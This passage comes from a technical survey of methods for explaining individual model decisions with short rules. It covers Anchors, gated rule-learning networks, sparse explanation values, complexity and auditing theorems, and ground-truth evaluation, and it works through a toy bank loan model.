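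Koriche and colleagues also tested a faster version that counts only the exceptions inside the rule. On the loan model it would return a correct rule, but in the experiments its rules were usually less precise than the full version's, probably because of overfitting. With 60 yes/no features there are about 5.5 million sets of five conditions, and each covers only about 31 of the 1,000 random inputs, so some sets will have few exceptions by chance. The full version favours broader rules, which cover more of the sample. On two datasets, the faster version's rules could become less precise as k increased, which is consistent with overfitting, while the full version's rules kept improving.

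The main experiment used a neural network as the black box and 100 instances from each of 25 datasets. The table shows the results for k = 5.

| | Full version | Faster version | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median error across datasets | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| Lowest and highest error | 0.02–0.66 | 0.03–0.69 | 0.28–0.97 |
| Average solver time per explanation | 0.3 to 60 seconds | 0.03 to 36 seconds | Under 1 second in total |

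The full version had a lower error than Anchors on every dataset, and the faster version did on all but one. But the figures for Anchors are too poor to represent the method fairly. Koriche and colleagues had set Anchors to a precision of 99.5%, yet on one credit dataset its error was 0.97, meaning the model gave the opposite prediction for nearly every input the rule covered. They explain that an anchor's conclusion sometimes differed from the model's prediction for the instance. An anchor's conclusion is by definition that prediction, so the mismatch suggests a problem with the software or how they set it up.

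The test inputs also put Anchors at a disadvantage. Anchors normally perturbs rows of real data, but Koriche and colleagues measured the error on random strings of yes/no values. They had divided each attribute into three ranges. If each range became a separate feature, a random string could put a person's income in all three ranges or in none. With 20 such attributes, only about three strings in a billion would describe a possible person.

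The solver's own results show more about how a length limit affects correctness. The average error was 0.05 or less, the level that the usual Anchors threshold requires, on only three of the 25 datasets, and it was above 0.20 on five. Better rules may exist, because the full version reached its one-minute time limit on most datasets and returned the best rule it had found by then. Even so, five conditions were often too few to describe a neural network's prediction without many exceptions, at least on inputs of this kind.

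The method also has a theoretical guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average error of its explanations is at most ε above the lowest rate of mistakes that any rule with k conditions can achieve as a classifier, provided that the number of samples m satisfies

$$m \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\left(k \ln d + \ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right)$$

where d is the number of features. For k = 5, d = 60, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this requires about 4,800 samples. Koriche and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds only on average over instances, not for each one. The rule {A} shows why. It is wrong about 2 of the 16 applicants, a rate of 1/8, but both are among the eight whom it covers, so its error as an explanation is 1/4.

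### Networks that learn short rules

The methods so far look for one rule at a time. Another approach trains a neural network whose structure can be read as a set of rules, with a penalty that removes conditions from the rules during training. This produces a rule set for the whole model, and an individual's explanation is whichever rule applies to them.

*Learning Accurate and Interpretable Decision Rule Sets from Neural Networks* (Qiao, Wang and Lin, 2021) uses a two-layer network. Each unit in the first layer represents a rule. A positive weight means the rule requires a feature to be present, a negative weight means it requires the feature to be absent, and a weight of zero leaves the feature out of the rule. The second layer predicts the positive class if at least one rule applies.

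Ordinary training makes many weights small but hardly ever makes them exactly zero, so almost every feature would remain in every rule. Counting the non-zero weights and penalising that number, which is known as L0 regularisation, would solve the problem. But the count jumps suddenly when a weight reaches zero, and neural networks learn by following smooth changes in a loss function. Qiao and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by a gate, a random switch that is either 1 (open) or 0 (closed). Training adjusts the probability that each gate is open, and the expected number of open gates changes smoothly. The full loss is

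$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}} + \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \pi_j\Big(1 + \sum_{i=1}^{D}\pi_{ij}\Big)$$

The first term, the binary cross-entropy, measures how badly the network predicts the labels. There are m possible rules and D features. The probability that rule j stays in the set is π_j, and the probability that feature i stays in rule j is π_ij. The sum is the expected number of rules plus the expected number of conditions in them.

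If the rule set makes the decisions itself, each rule is correct by construction, because any input that satisfies it gets the positive prediction. If the rule set is a surrogate for another model, its rules can have exceptions in that model's predictions, as LORE's can. In both cases, no rule applies to a person with a negative prediction. A bank that wanted rules for its denials would have to make denial the positive class.

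The penalty can remove a true condition here too. To describe the loan model completely, a network needs two rules with two conditions each, or six rules and conditions in total. Suppose, for simplicity, that the loss is the share of applicants the network gets wrong plus λ for each rule and condition. The full description then has a loss of 6λ. The single rule "if income is low, then deny" has a loss of 2λ plus 1/8 for its two mistakes, which is lower once λ exceeds about 0.03, and it remains the best choice until λ reaches 0.125. In this range, the applicant's explanation is {A}, which is correct for the network but false for the bank's model. Above 0.125, the network approves everybody.

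Qiao and colleagues compared their network with other methods for learning rule sets. The table shows some of their results on the income data. Column generation is an optimisation method that builds a rule set piece by piece, and Bayesian rule sets are learned with a statistical preference for small sets.

| Method | Accuracy | Rules plus conditions | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated network | 82.97% | 86.0 | 13.5 |
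| Column generation | 82.67% | 120.0 | 3.8 |
| Bayesian rule sets | 79.35% | 16.8 | 3.0 |
| Ordinary neural network | 84.33% | – | – |

The gated network produced the most accurate rule set, which was also smaller than the one from column generation, but its rules averaged 13.5 conditions each. Qiao and colleagues explain that their penalty is based on the size of the whole set, not the length of each rule. A few long rules can therefore receive a smaller penalty than many short ones, but someone who is given a rule to explain a decision has to read one of the long ones.

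More recent work adds gates to a network with alternating "and" and "or" layers. Jaimovitch-López, Bergamin and colleagues, in *Integrating L0 regularization into Multi-layer Logical Perceptron for Interpretable Classification*, tested the idea on positions from the board game Connect 4, and Bergamin, Confalonieri and Aiolli (2025), in *(Sometimes) Less is More*, extended it to six more datasets. To set a gate during training, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1, stretches the range slightly at both ends, and cuts off anything below 0 or above 1. The gate can then be exactly 0 or exactly 1 but still responds smoothly to training. The probability that gate g is open is

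$$P(\text{gate } g \text{ open}) = \text{sigmoid}\left(\log\alpha_g - \beta\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\right)$$

where training adjusts α_g and the other three values are fixed. (γ and ζ are the ends of the stretched range, so γ is slightly below 0 and ζ slightly above 1.) The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{MSE} + \lambda \sum_{g} |g|\, P(\text{gate } g \text{ open}) + \lambda' L_2$$

MSE is the mean squared error of the predictions, |g| is the number of weights that gate g controls, and the last term penalizes large weights. Each gate controls all the weights that leave one unit, so closing a gate on an input feature removes that feature from every rule in the next layer. After training, the program rounds the weights and gates to 0 or 1 and extracts the rules. Rounding can change the network's predictions, so the rules may not describe the trained network exactly.

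The table compares the best rule sets with and without the gates. The F1 scores measure how well the rules predict the true labels, and size is the total length of all the rules.

| Dataset | F1 without gates | Size | F1 with gates | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.768 | 485 | 0.781 | 273 |
| Bank marketing | 0.718 | 516 | 0.731 | 610 |
| Connect 4 | 0.586 | 7,687 | 0.580 | 2,303 |
| Letter recognition | 0.810 | 7,335 | 0.655 | 1,779 |
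| Gamma-ray telescope | 0.795 | 921 | 0.794 | 894 |
| Mushrooms | 1.000 | 43 | 1.000 | 43 |
| Wine | 0.932 | 40 | 0.906 | 34 |

On Connect 4 the rule set shrank by 70% with almost no loss, but on letter recognition it shrank by 76% and F1 fell from 0.810 to 0.655. Bergamin and colleagues suggest a smaller λ for such cases, but they used 0.001 throughout and left tuning for later work. The two columns differ in network depth as well as gates. On both datasets, the best network without gates had three hidden layers, and the best one with gates had only one.

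In two example rule sets for the mushroom data, the longest rule had seven conditions in the set without gates and three in the set with them. The seven conditions included the colour of the cap, the veil and two parts of the stalk.

Neither team measured fidelity, because they trained their networks on labels rather than another model's predictions. Their results show how much accuracy falls as the rule set shrinks. To use such a network as a surrogate, a developer would train it on the black box's predictions and then check each rule's precision.

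### When average fidelity favours the wrong explanation

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) measured both the average fidelity of an explanation and its error on the cases it describes. They studied linear explanations, which give weights to at most k features. The weighted sum must equal the model's output for the instance, a requirement they call anchoring (unrelated to the Anchors method). For example, a customer whose interest rate is 8% might learn that a low debt ratio took 3 points off the rate and a short credit history added 11.

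The fidelity error is the average squared difference between the explanation's output and the model's over a whole neighbourhood. The relevance error covers only the inputs with the same weighted sum as the instance. For a classifier, it is the share of those inputs that get a different prediction.

A rule is a special case of such an explanation, in which all the named features have equal weight and contribute to the sum in the same direction for the instance. Another input can then reach the same sum only by matching the instance on every named feature, so the region is the rule's box and the relevance error is 1 minus the rule's precision. With other weights, differences in two features can cancel out, so the region may also include inputs that differ from the instance on both.

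Koriche and colleagues compared LIME with an exact solver and with their own faster approximate method, which performed almost as well as the solver. They used 16 datasets, with ten instances from each, and set k to 5. To create neighbours, the program flipped each yes/no feature with probability 0.27. LIME had a lower fidelity error than the solver on 14 of the 16 datasets, but a higher relevance error on 15 and an equal one on the other. The table shows four of the classification datasets.

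| Dataset | Fidelity error, solver | Fidelity error, LIME | Relevance error, solver | Relevance error, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit approval | 0.107 | 0.108 | 0.007 | 0.043 |
| Income | 0.152 | 0.144 | 0.094 | 0.136 |
| Re-arrest | 0.106 | 0.095 | 0.070 | 0.137 |
| Nomao | 0.227 | 0.190 | 0.225 | 0.405 |

LIME usually had the best average fidelity, but its explanations were wrong more often about cases like the one being explained. This happens because LIME does not have to reproduce the model's output for that case, and it failed to do so in all 160 tasks. The further it was from that output, the larger its advantage in fidelity tended to be (the correlation was 0.92). More data did not help LIME. On all four datasets used to test this, the other two methods had a lower relevance error with 100 samples than LIME had with 100,000.

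The same problem affects rules that come from a surrogate. Suppose the surrogate makes the same prediction for everything the rule covers, and this is also the black box's prediction for the instance. Even if all the surrogate's errors fall inside the rule, the rule's share of exceptions is limited by

$$1 - \text{precision}(R) \le \frac{\text{error of the surrogate}}{\text{coverage}(R)}$$

with all three quantities measured on the same distribution. The surrogate tree that splits only on income reaches this limit. It is wrong about 1/8 of applicants and {A} covers half of them, which gives 1/4, the actual share of exceptions.

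Longer rules cover fewer inputs, so the surrogate's fidelity guarantees less about them. If every feature is equally likely to be yes or no, a rule with five conditions covers 1/32 of inputs, and its error rate can be up to 32 times the surrogate's. A surrogate with a 1% error rate could therefore produce a rule that fails on 32% of the inputs it covers. Koriche and colleagues prove a similar limit for their linear explanations. Their neighbourhood was concentrated around the instance, which lowers the factor for five features from 32 to 4.8. The largest ratio they measured for their own methods was 1.95.

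On the four datasets for which Koriche and colleagues varied k from 1 to 8, the relevance error of their methods fell with every feature they added, so shorter explanations were less accurate. A short explanation is easier to justify by a surrogate's fidelity, but it leaves out more of what the model uses.

These errors may be larger or smaller for rules. Koriche and colleagues left Anchors out because it does not produce linear explanations, and their way of flipping features can create impossible people, such as someone in two age ranges at once. Even so, average fidelity is the wrong score for choosing a rule.

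### Training the model to have short explanations

If a model's complexity often makes short rules false, a developer can change the model. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* that people affected by a decision need only the explanation of their own case to be simple, not the whole model. They measure the simplicity of an explanation with the sparse explanation value (SEV), which compares a person with a reference, a typical member of the other class.

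SEV has two main versions. SEV⁻ is the smallest number of the person's features that must be set to the reference values to change the decision, so it is a counterfactual. SEV⁺ starts from the reference and is the smallest number of features that must be set to the person's values to produce the person's decision, so it is closer to a factual rule.

If the reference in the loan model is an approved applicant with "no" for all four features, an applicant with "yes" for all four has an SEV⁻ of 1, since changing income alone leads to approval. That applicant's SEV⁺ is 2, because the reference applicant would be denied only with a low income and one of the other two problems. The explanation is therefore {A, B} or {A, C}.

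But suppose the typical approved customer has a good income and high debt. Giving this reference a low income is enough for a denial, so SEV⁺ is 1 and the explanation is {A}, which is false when read as a rule. For the features that the rule leaves out, SEV⁺ tests only the reference's values.

Sun and colleagues found that ordinary models often have low values already. On the German credit data, the average SEV⁺ was between 1.00 and 1.10 for four kinds of model, and the average SEV⁻ was between 1.29 and 1.74, although three of the models used up to 20 features. They then trained models to lower the values further. To reduce SEV⁺, they add this term to the usual loss:

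$$\ell = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min\Big(\max_{j}\ g(r_{j \leftarrow x_i}),\ T\Big)$$

Here n is the number of people in the training data who get the decision of interest, such as a denial, and g is the model's probability for that decision. The input to g is the reference with feature j set to person i's value, and T is the cut-off for the decision, usually 0.5. The term rewards the model when changing one feature of the reference is enough to produce the decision. The reward stops increasing at T, so making the decision more certain adds nothing. Another term keeps the reference on the other side of the cut-off.

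On the income data, the average SEV⁺ was 1.95 for one logistic regression and 2.30 for another. Training with the new term reduced the average to 1.00, with a negligible loss of accuracy. Every decision then had a one-feature explanation, even though the new model had no zero weights and so used every feature. The new term increased the training time of a small neural network on the same data from 61 to 164 seconds.

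An obvious objection is that this changes the model being explained. In the loan example, the simplest way for the bank to give one-feature explanations is to deny everyone with a low income. The rule {A} then becomes correct, but only because two kinds of applicant who used to get loans no longer do. An applicant whom the old model refused last month is also entitled to the reasons for that decision, which the new model cannot provide.

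The reply is weaker when a bank is choosing its next model. If the bank uses the retrained model to make decisions, explanations of that model explain the actual decisions. It then matters whether the decisions are as good as before, and retraining sometimes lowers accuracy. On the re-arrest data, Sun and colleagues did not allow explanations to mention age or sex. Before retraining, 34% of the people concerned had no explanation under this restriction, because changing all their other features would not have changed the prediction. Afterwards the figure was 3%, and the average number of features in an explanation fell from 3.20 to 1.28. Accuracy fell from 0.68 to 0.65. The number of previous offences became the main feature in almost all explanations, so retraining had changed the content of the explanations as well as their length.

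An explanation can also be short because of the reference chosen. Sun, Wang and Rudin (2024), in *Improving Decision Sparsity*, note that SEV⁻ tends to be smaller when the reference is further away. In their example, a 21-year-old is told that the decision would change if their credit history were 15 years long instead of 3, which would require having had credit since age six. They propose using several references, one for each cluster of people in the other class, so that each person has one nearby. For the same FICO customer, the explanation had one, two or three features depending on how they chose the reference.

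The 2024 follow-up also proposes a milder way to choose the model. For some types of model, a program can list all the models that are about equally accurate and pick the one with the shortest explanations. This limits the loss of accuracy in advance, but equally accurate models can still decide individual cases differently. The same idea works for rule ensembles, which add up the weighted votes of all the rules that an input satisfies. A "locally interpretable" ensemble can contain many rules, but training penalises the number needed to explain each prediction.

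SEV also works on a model that will not be retrained. Sun and colleagues compared SEV⁻ with DiCE, a method that generates counterfactuals, on a fixed model of re-arrest. For one person, DiCE changed the prediction from "will reoffend" to "won't reoffend" by raising the number of juvenile crimes from one to five. SEV⁻ changed it by lowering the number of previous offences by one. Sun and colleagues call the DiCE explanation nonsensical. It is useless as advice, but if the model does make that prediction, the explanation is true, and an auditor would learn more from it than from the SEV⁻ explanation.

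## What has been proved about short and correct rules

For some predictions, every correct rule is long. Suppose a bank's model looks at eleven yes/no features. It approves everyone whose income is not low and denies everyone whose income is low, except for ten kinds of low-income applicant. Each kind differs from one denied customer in a different one of the other ten features. The rule "if income is low, then deny" is right for 1,014 of the 1,024 combinations of those ten features, so its precision is 0.99. But changing any one of the customer's eleven features changes the decision, so a correct rule for her must contain all eleven conditions. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021) point out in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* that models like this are easy to construct.

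Much of the theory therefore deals with nearly correct rules. It covers how hard they are to find, what a reader can conclude from one, and how an outsider can check them.

### Why the shortest rule is hard to find

Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, call a set S of features δ-relevant for an instance x if

$$P_z\big(f(z) = f(x) \mid z_S = x_S\big) \ge \delta$$

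where z_S = x_S means that z has the same values as x for the features in S. They assume yes/no features and equally likely inputs. A δ-relevant set is then a rule with a precision of at least δ, so δ is the precision threshold here, which for Anchors was τ. In the loan model, {A} is δ-relevant for every δ up to 3/4, and {A, B} is δ-relevant for every δ. (At δ = 1, the sets from which nothing can be dropped are the abductive explanations.)

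Wäldchen and colleagues study how hard it is to decide whether a δ-relevant set with at most k features exists for a Boolean circuit, a model built from "and", "or" and "not". They prove that this problem is NP^PP-complete for 1/2 ≤ δ < 1. NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, even if finding one takes very long. PP contains majority questions, such as whether more than half of all inputs satisfy a formula. In an NP^PP problem, checking a proposed solution can require the answer to a majority question. "Complete" means the problem is as hard as any in its class.

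The earlier example of a table with 34 features has both difficulties. There are 17 billion possible rules, and checking a ten-feature rule exactly takes about 17 million queries even if every feature is yes/no.

Sampling removes most of the second difficulty. Suppose the program must accept sets whose precision is at least δ and reject those whose precision is below δ − γ, but may do either in between. Then 2 ln 3 / γ² random inputs are enough to judge a set correctly with probability at least 2/3. For γ = 0.05, that is 879 inputs. Repeating the test makes errors rarer.

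Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, even with this tolerance, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee finding a set of features whose size is within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, for any α between 0 and 1, unless P = NP. (An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.) Returning all d features already guarantees a factor of d, so the theorem leaves little room for a better guarantee.

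The proof converts a logical formula into a model. Finding true/false values that satisfy such a formula is a standard problem that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve unless P = NP. In the model, each variable in the formula has its own group of yes/no features and counts as true only if all of them are yes. The model also has many extra features. It denies a loan if the variables' values satisfy the formula or if every extra feature is yes. In the instance being explained, every feature is yes.

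If the puzzle has a solution, a fairly short rule exists, which fixes the bundles of the variables that should be true. The other bundles vary at random and almost always contain a no, so they count as false. If the puzzle has no solution, only the extra features can produce a denial, and the rule must name nearly all of them. The list of extra features can be far longer than the bundles, so even a rough estimate of the shortest rule's length would be enough to tell whether the puzzle has a solution.

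*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) notes that the beam search in Anchors has no proven limit on how much longer its rules can be than the shortest ones.

### Settling for a rule that cannot lose a condition

It is easier to find a rule that is minimal by inclusion, meaning that no smaller subset of its conditions meets the threshold, though a different rule may be shorter. For correct rules, a program can find a minimal one by deleting redundant conditions one at a time. Checking whether a condition is redundant is fast for a decision tree.

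Below δ = 1, this procedure can fail. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that amounts to a bank that checks applicants for three problems and denies everyone except those with exactly two. For an applicant with all three, the full rule has a precision of 1. Rules with one or two of the conditions have a precision of 1/2, but the rule with no conditions has a precision of 5/8. At a threshold of 0.6, deleting any single condition from the full rule lowers the precision too far, so the procedure returns all three conditions even though the rule with no conditions meets the threshold.

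Arenas and colleagues prove that no other procedure can always solve the problem in polynomial time unless P = NP. The table gives their results for decision trees with yes/no features and equally likely inputs.

| Decision tree | Smallest set | Set minimal by inclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Any tree, δ = 1 | Hard | Polynomial time |
| Any tree, δ below 1 | Hard | Hard when the user chooses δ |
| Monotone tree | No fast method given | Polynomial time |
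| Tree with a bounded split number | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |

In a monotone tree, changing a feature from no to yes can change the prediction in only one direction. The loan model has this property because an extra problem never turns a denial into an approval. In a tree with a bounded split number, only a few features appear both inside and outside any one branch. For trees in general, *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) shows that even the size of the smallest set is hard to approximate.

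A weaker requirement is that no single condition can be removed, even if several could be removed together. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* that a program can find such a rule in polynomial time for any decision tree. The full rule in the three-problem example meets this requirement, which shows how weak it is.

Another way around the difficulty is to change the measure of error. In *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2021) propose limiting the share of all inputs that both satisfy the rule and get a different prediction. Adding a condition can never raise this share, so deleting conditions one at a time works again. But the share can also fall just because a rule covers fewer inputs. In the loan model, it is 1/8 for {A} and 1/16 for {B, C, D}. A limit of 0.1 therefore rejects {A}, whose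 precision is 3/4, and accepts {B, C, D}, whose precision is only 1/2.

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, show that the difficulty largely disappears if one global set of features is used for everybody. They compute the precision for each person with the features in the set fixed at that person's values, then average over all the people. For the loan model, the average is 0.81 for income alone, 0.875 for income and debt, and 1 when credit history is added. Adding a feature can lower the precision for some people but never lowers the average. If the distribution is a fixed dataset, a program can find a set that is minimal by inclusion in polynomial time for any black box, and can also get within a constant factor of the smallest size. For single predictions, they prove that no bounded approximation is possible. However, a refused applicant learns little from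 the global set, because it names the features that matter to the bank but not the values that led to the refusal.

### A guarantee for most instances

Blanc and colleagues keep the explanation local but give up the guarantee for every instance. Their bound depends on the model's average certificate complexity, C(f), which is the length of an input's shortest correct rule, averaged over all inputs. In the loan model, the eight applicants whose income is not low each have a correct rule with one condition, and the other eight need two, so C(f) is 1.5.

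For yes/no features and equally likely inputs, their algorithm returns a rule with an error of at most ε for all but a share η of instances. The rule's length is at most a polynomial in C(f), 1/ε and 1/η, however many features the model has. The number of queries is polynomial in the same quantities and d. The theorem assumes nothing else about the model but is useful only if C(f) is small.

The algorithm builds a rule one condition at a time, as Anchors does, but at each step it adds the feature that lowers noise sensitivity the most. Noise sensitivity is the chance that the prediction changes when each feature has a small probability of getting a new random value.

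The difference matters for the earlier model that denies a loan exactly when debt and credit history have the same value. Anchors cannot use precision to choose which condition to add first for this model. If each feature has a 10% chance of getting a new random value, the noise sensitivity is 0.095. Fixing debt or credit history lowers it to 0.05, while fixing any other feature leaves it unchanged. The algorithm therefore finds the two relevant features, whereas the greedy version of Anchors might include every irrelevant one. Blanc and colleagues add that the beam search fails on similar examples.

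This is consistent with the hardness theorem because the algorithm may fail on some instances, and Blanc and colleagues compare the length of its rules with the model's average, not with the shortest rule for the same person. Someone whose decision could be explained by a single condition may still get a much longer rule.

The bound is also very loose. Working through the proof shows that the permitted length grows with at least the 27th power of 1/(εη). If ε and η are both 0.05, the bound allows more than 10^70 conditions, ignoring constant factors, which is far more than the number of features in any dataset. The algorithm may do much better in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee that a bank would get a rule with five conditions.

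The failures could also affect all of a bank's customers, because real customers are not spread evenly over the possible inputs. With 34 yes/no features, 5% of those inputs is about 860 million combinations.

### What an imperfect anchor rules out

Once a program has found a rule, a reader may want to know what it reveals about other cases. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, define this in terms of the models that a reader can exclude. Suppose the reader knows only that the bank's model f belongs to a class F, such as all decision trees. After the decision about an instance x₀, the remaining candidates are

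$$F_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in F : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}$$

The explanation narrows F_predict to F_explain, the subset of models for which the explanation is also true. Suppose we draw n customers at random and list a model's outputs for them. The explanation is informative if, for large enough n, there is a positive probability of drawing customers for whom some model in F_predict gives a list of outputs that no model in F_explain gives.

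For anchors, the explanation consists of the rule and its exact precision. Günther and colleagues assume numerical features with a positive probability density everywhere and prove three results:

- If the model can be a tree of any depth, an anchor with a precision strictly between 0 and 1 is uninformative.
- If the tree has a known maximum depth, anchors of any precision are informative.
- If the precision is exactly 1, an anchor is informative even for trees of any depth.

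The first result follows from a simple construction. Suppose the anchor is "if debt is between 10,000 and 20,000, then deny", with a precision of 0.95. Given any finite list of customers with any decisions, except that the original applicant was denied, we can build a model that fits both the anchor and the list. We draw a box around every customer in the list who got a loan, making the boxes small enough that together they take up no more than 5% of the anchor's probability. The model approves everyone inside the boxes, plus just enough others within the anchor's region to bring the exceptions to exactly 5%, and denies everyone else. A sufficiently deep tree can represent this model, so the anchor doesn't rule out any such list.

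Limiting a tree's depth limits its number of leaves. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight, and some lists need all eight to reproduce the decisions. No leaf then remains to adjust the precision, so a given anchor rules out some of those lists. The anchor can still give very little information. A tree of depth 20 can have about a million leaves, and the proof then uses samples of roughly that size or larger. The result also does not show which lists are impossible.

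If a rule has a precision of 1, everyone in its region gets the stated prediction, apart from exceptions with a total probability of zero. Any list with an approval in that region is then almost certainly impossible.

This result does not matter to readers who want only what an anchor states, if they read it as a claim about an average. The construction starts with the customers and then builds a tree to fit them, whereas a real bank has its model before the next customers arrive. If the anchor's precision is 0.95, a random new customer who satisfies the rule has a 95% chance of a denial, and the chance that 20 such customers in a row all get loans is about 1 in 10^26. Günther and colleagues' definition still counts that outcome as possible, so it treats a precision of 0.9999 the same as one of 0.5. Günther and colleagues leave conclusions that hold with high probability to future research.

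The theorem does matter to someone who takes the rule to hold in every case. Bob, whom the life insurer turned down, wanted to know that it would also refuse Charlie if Charlie met the same conditions. Any precision below 1, even 0.9999, cannot assure him of that. Sampling alone cannot establish a precision of exactly 1, because a sample without exceptions may have missed rare ones.

The result also holds only if endless tiny exceptions are possible. The loan model has only 16 possible applicants, so the anchor {A} with precision 3/4 is informative. It means that exactly two of the eight low-income applicants get loans, so a sample that contains all eight cannot consist only of denials.

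Günther and colleagues address the practical objection that people use explanations to predict other cases and, in high-risk settings, expect those predictions to be reliable. They consider informativeness necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation. Providing more explanations would not solve the problem, because any finite number of non-overlapping anchors with precision below 1 remains uninformative for trees of any depth. Switching to SHAP would not solve it either, because they prove a similar result for SHAP. A bank could help by publishing the maximum depth of its tree along with the rule.

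### What it costs to check rules from outside

Someone who doesn't trust the bank needs to check whether its rules match its decisions. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) consider an auditor who sees a random sample of customers, with the decision and explanation each received, but cannot query the model on other inputs. A consumer group that collects letters from refused applicants could be in this position.

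An explanation's local loss is the share of customers in its region for whom it gives the wrong prediction. For a rule, this is 1 minus the precision. The auditor wants to estimate how many customers received an explanation whose local loss is at or above some limit.

Only customers who satisfy a rule provide evidence about its precision, so rules with low coverage need large samples. Suppose an auditor wants 59 customers who satisfy the rule, because 59 matches in a row were enough for an anchor to pass at a threshold of 0.95. The table shows how many customers the auditor must sample on average if every feature is independent and equally likely to be yes or no.

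| Conditions in the rule | Coverage | Customers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 236 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 1,888 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | About 60,000 |
| 20 | About 1 in a million | About 62 million |

An auditor might hope to avoid this by combining weak evidence about many rules. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that this doesn't work in general. Let c be the smallest coverage of any explanation and ε the larger of two tolerances for error in the estimate. For every auditing method, there is a model and a set of box-shaped rules for which the estimate is wrong with a probability of at least 1/3 whenever the number of customers is at most

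$$n = \frac{k_1}{\varepsilon \, c^{\,1 - k_2 \varepsilon}}$$

where k₁ and k₂ are constants. The required sample therefore grows almost in proportion to 1/c. The proof assumes tolerances below 1/48, a loss limit below 1/3, a coverage c smaller than the square of one of the tolerances, and roughly that at least one feature is continuous. It constructs models for which a small number of customers from a region reveals nothing about whether the rule is accurate, so pooling the regions does not help.

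They also give an auditing method whose sample size grows in proportion to 1/c, so coverage is the main factor in how many samples an audit needs. The lower bound is more useful as a rate of growth than as a practical sample size, because k₁ is very small.

Shorter rules are therefore easier to audit, even though they are more likely to have exceptions. If a bank gives every refused applicant a rule with 20 conditions, the rules may be correct, but a consumer group has almost no chance of confirming that. The group could easily expose the error in {A}, because half of all applicants satisfy that rule.

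An auditor who can query the model needs only 59 queries, whatever the rule's coverage, because they can create inputs that satisfy the rule, as Anchors does. However, the result applies to these artificial inputs. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access to the model. Even a successful audit would show only that the explanations match the decisions, and the explanations could still mislead in other ways.

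### From all models to one model

The hardness theorems concern the worst case in a large family of models. Wäldchen and colleagues' proof uses circuits that contain logic puzzles, and the theorem does not show whether a model trained on credit records contains anything similar. Wäldchen and colleagues stress that the task may still be possible in practice, since people regularly solve hard optimisation problems. Izza, Huang and colleagues found that relevant sets were easy to compute in their experiments with decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers and several related kinds of model. They also found that when no single condition could be removed from a rule, usually no group of conditions could be removed either, so cases like the three-problem bank were uncommon.

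The auditing theorem has a similar limit. It shows that for every auditing method, some model is hard to audit, but it does not show that a given bank's model is. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect anchors to be auditable for tables with few features. For images, they expect anchors to have extremely small coverage, because almost no real picture looks like part of a dog pasted onto another scene.

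The theorems also cannot show how often a short rule is wrong on a particular dataset. The customer at the start of this section needs a rule with eleven conditions because ten very similar applicants got loans. Whether a real bank has many customers like her depends on its model and on who applies.

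## Tests in which the true rule is known

A researcher can test whether an explanation method returns correct rules by applying it to a model whose rule is already known. The researcher writes a rule, such as "deny if income is low and debt is high", and uses it as the model. The method can query the model but cannot see the rule, and the researcher can easily check its answer against the rule.

Guidotti (2021), in *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth*, argues that measuring fidelity cannot replace a test against the true rule, because an explanation can lead to the same decisions as the model while giving different reasons. The rule {B} does this for high-debt customers at the bank where all such customers have low incomes. Guidotti's method therefore generates artificial classifiers whose reason for each decision is known by design.

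### Marking the answer

Let T be the set of conditions in the true rule and E the set in the explanation. Two common scores are

$$\text{condition precision} = \frac{|E \cap T|}{|E|} \qquad \text{condition recall} = \frac{|E \cap T|}{|T|}$$

Extra conditions lower the condition precision, and missing conditions lower the condition recall. (Most papers call these scores simply precision and recall. They have nothing to do with the precision of a rule, which is a share of inputs.) The F1 score combines them:

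$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|E \cap T|}{|E| + |T|}$$

The Python library teex computes scores of this kind for rules, as its tutorial *Evaluation of explanation quality* shows.

Suppose two methods explain why the loan applicant with "yes" for all four features was denied. One returns {A} and the other returns {A, B, D}. They score as follows against the correct rule, {A, B}.

| Explanation | Condition precision | Condition recall | F1 | Precision of the rule |
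|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | 1 | 1/2 | 0.67 | 3/4 |
| {A, B, D} | 2/3 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 |

F1 ranks the two rules in the right order here, but it gives true and false explanations nearly the same score when rules are long. If the true rule has eight conditions, an explanation that leaves one out has exceptions and scores 0.933, while an explanation that keeps all eight and adds one has no exceptions and scores 0.941.

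The loan model has another correct rule, {A, C}. Compared with {A, B}, it gets an F1 of 1/2, which is lower than the score of the false rule {A}. An evaluator can avoid this problem by comparing the answer with every correct rule and keeping the best score. A simpler solution is to use a model that denies a loan exactly when all the conditions on one list hold. Every condition on the list is then necessary, so only one correct rule has no redundant conditions.

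Numerical conditions cause another problem. If a model denies everyone who owes more than 12,000, the rule "debt is above 10,000" is false, while "debt is above 13,000" is correct but narrower than necessary. Both rules get full marks if the score compares only the features, and zero if it requires the exact cut-off.

### Using counterfactuals to find missing conditions

Geng and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind on rule explanations, mainly to evaluate three of their own methods. Two of these rely on what they call the duality theorem.

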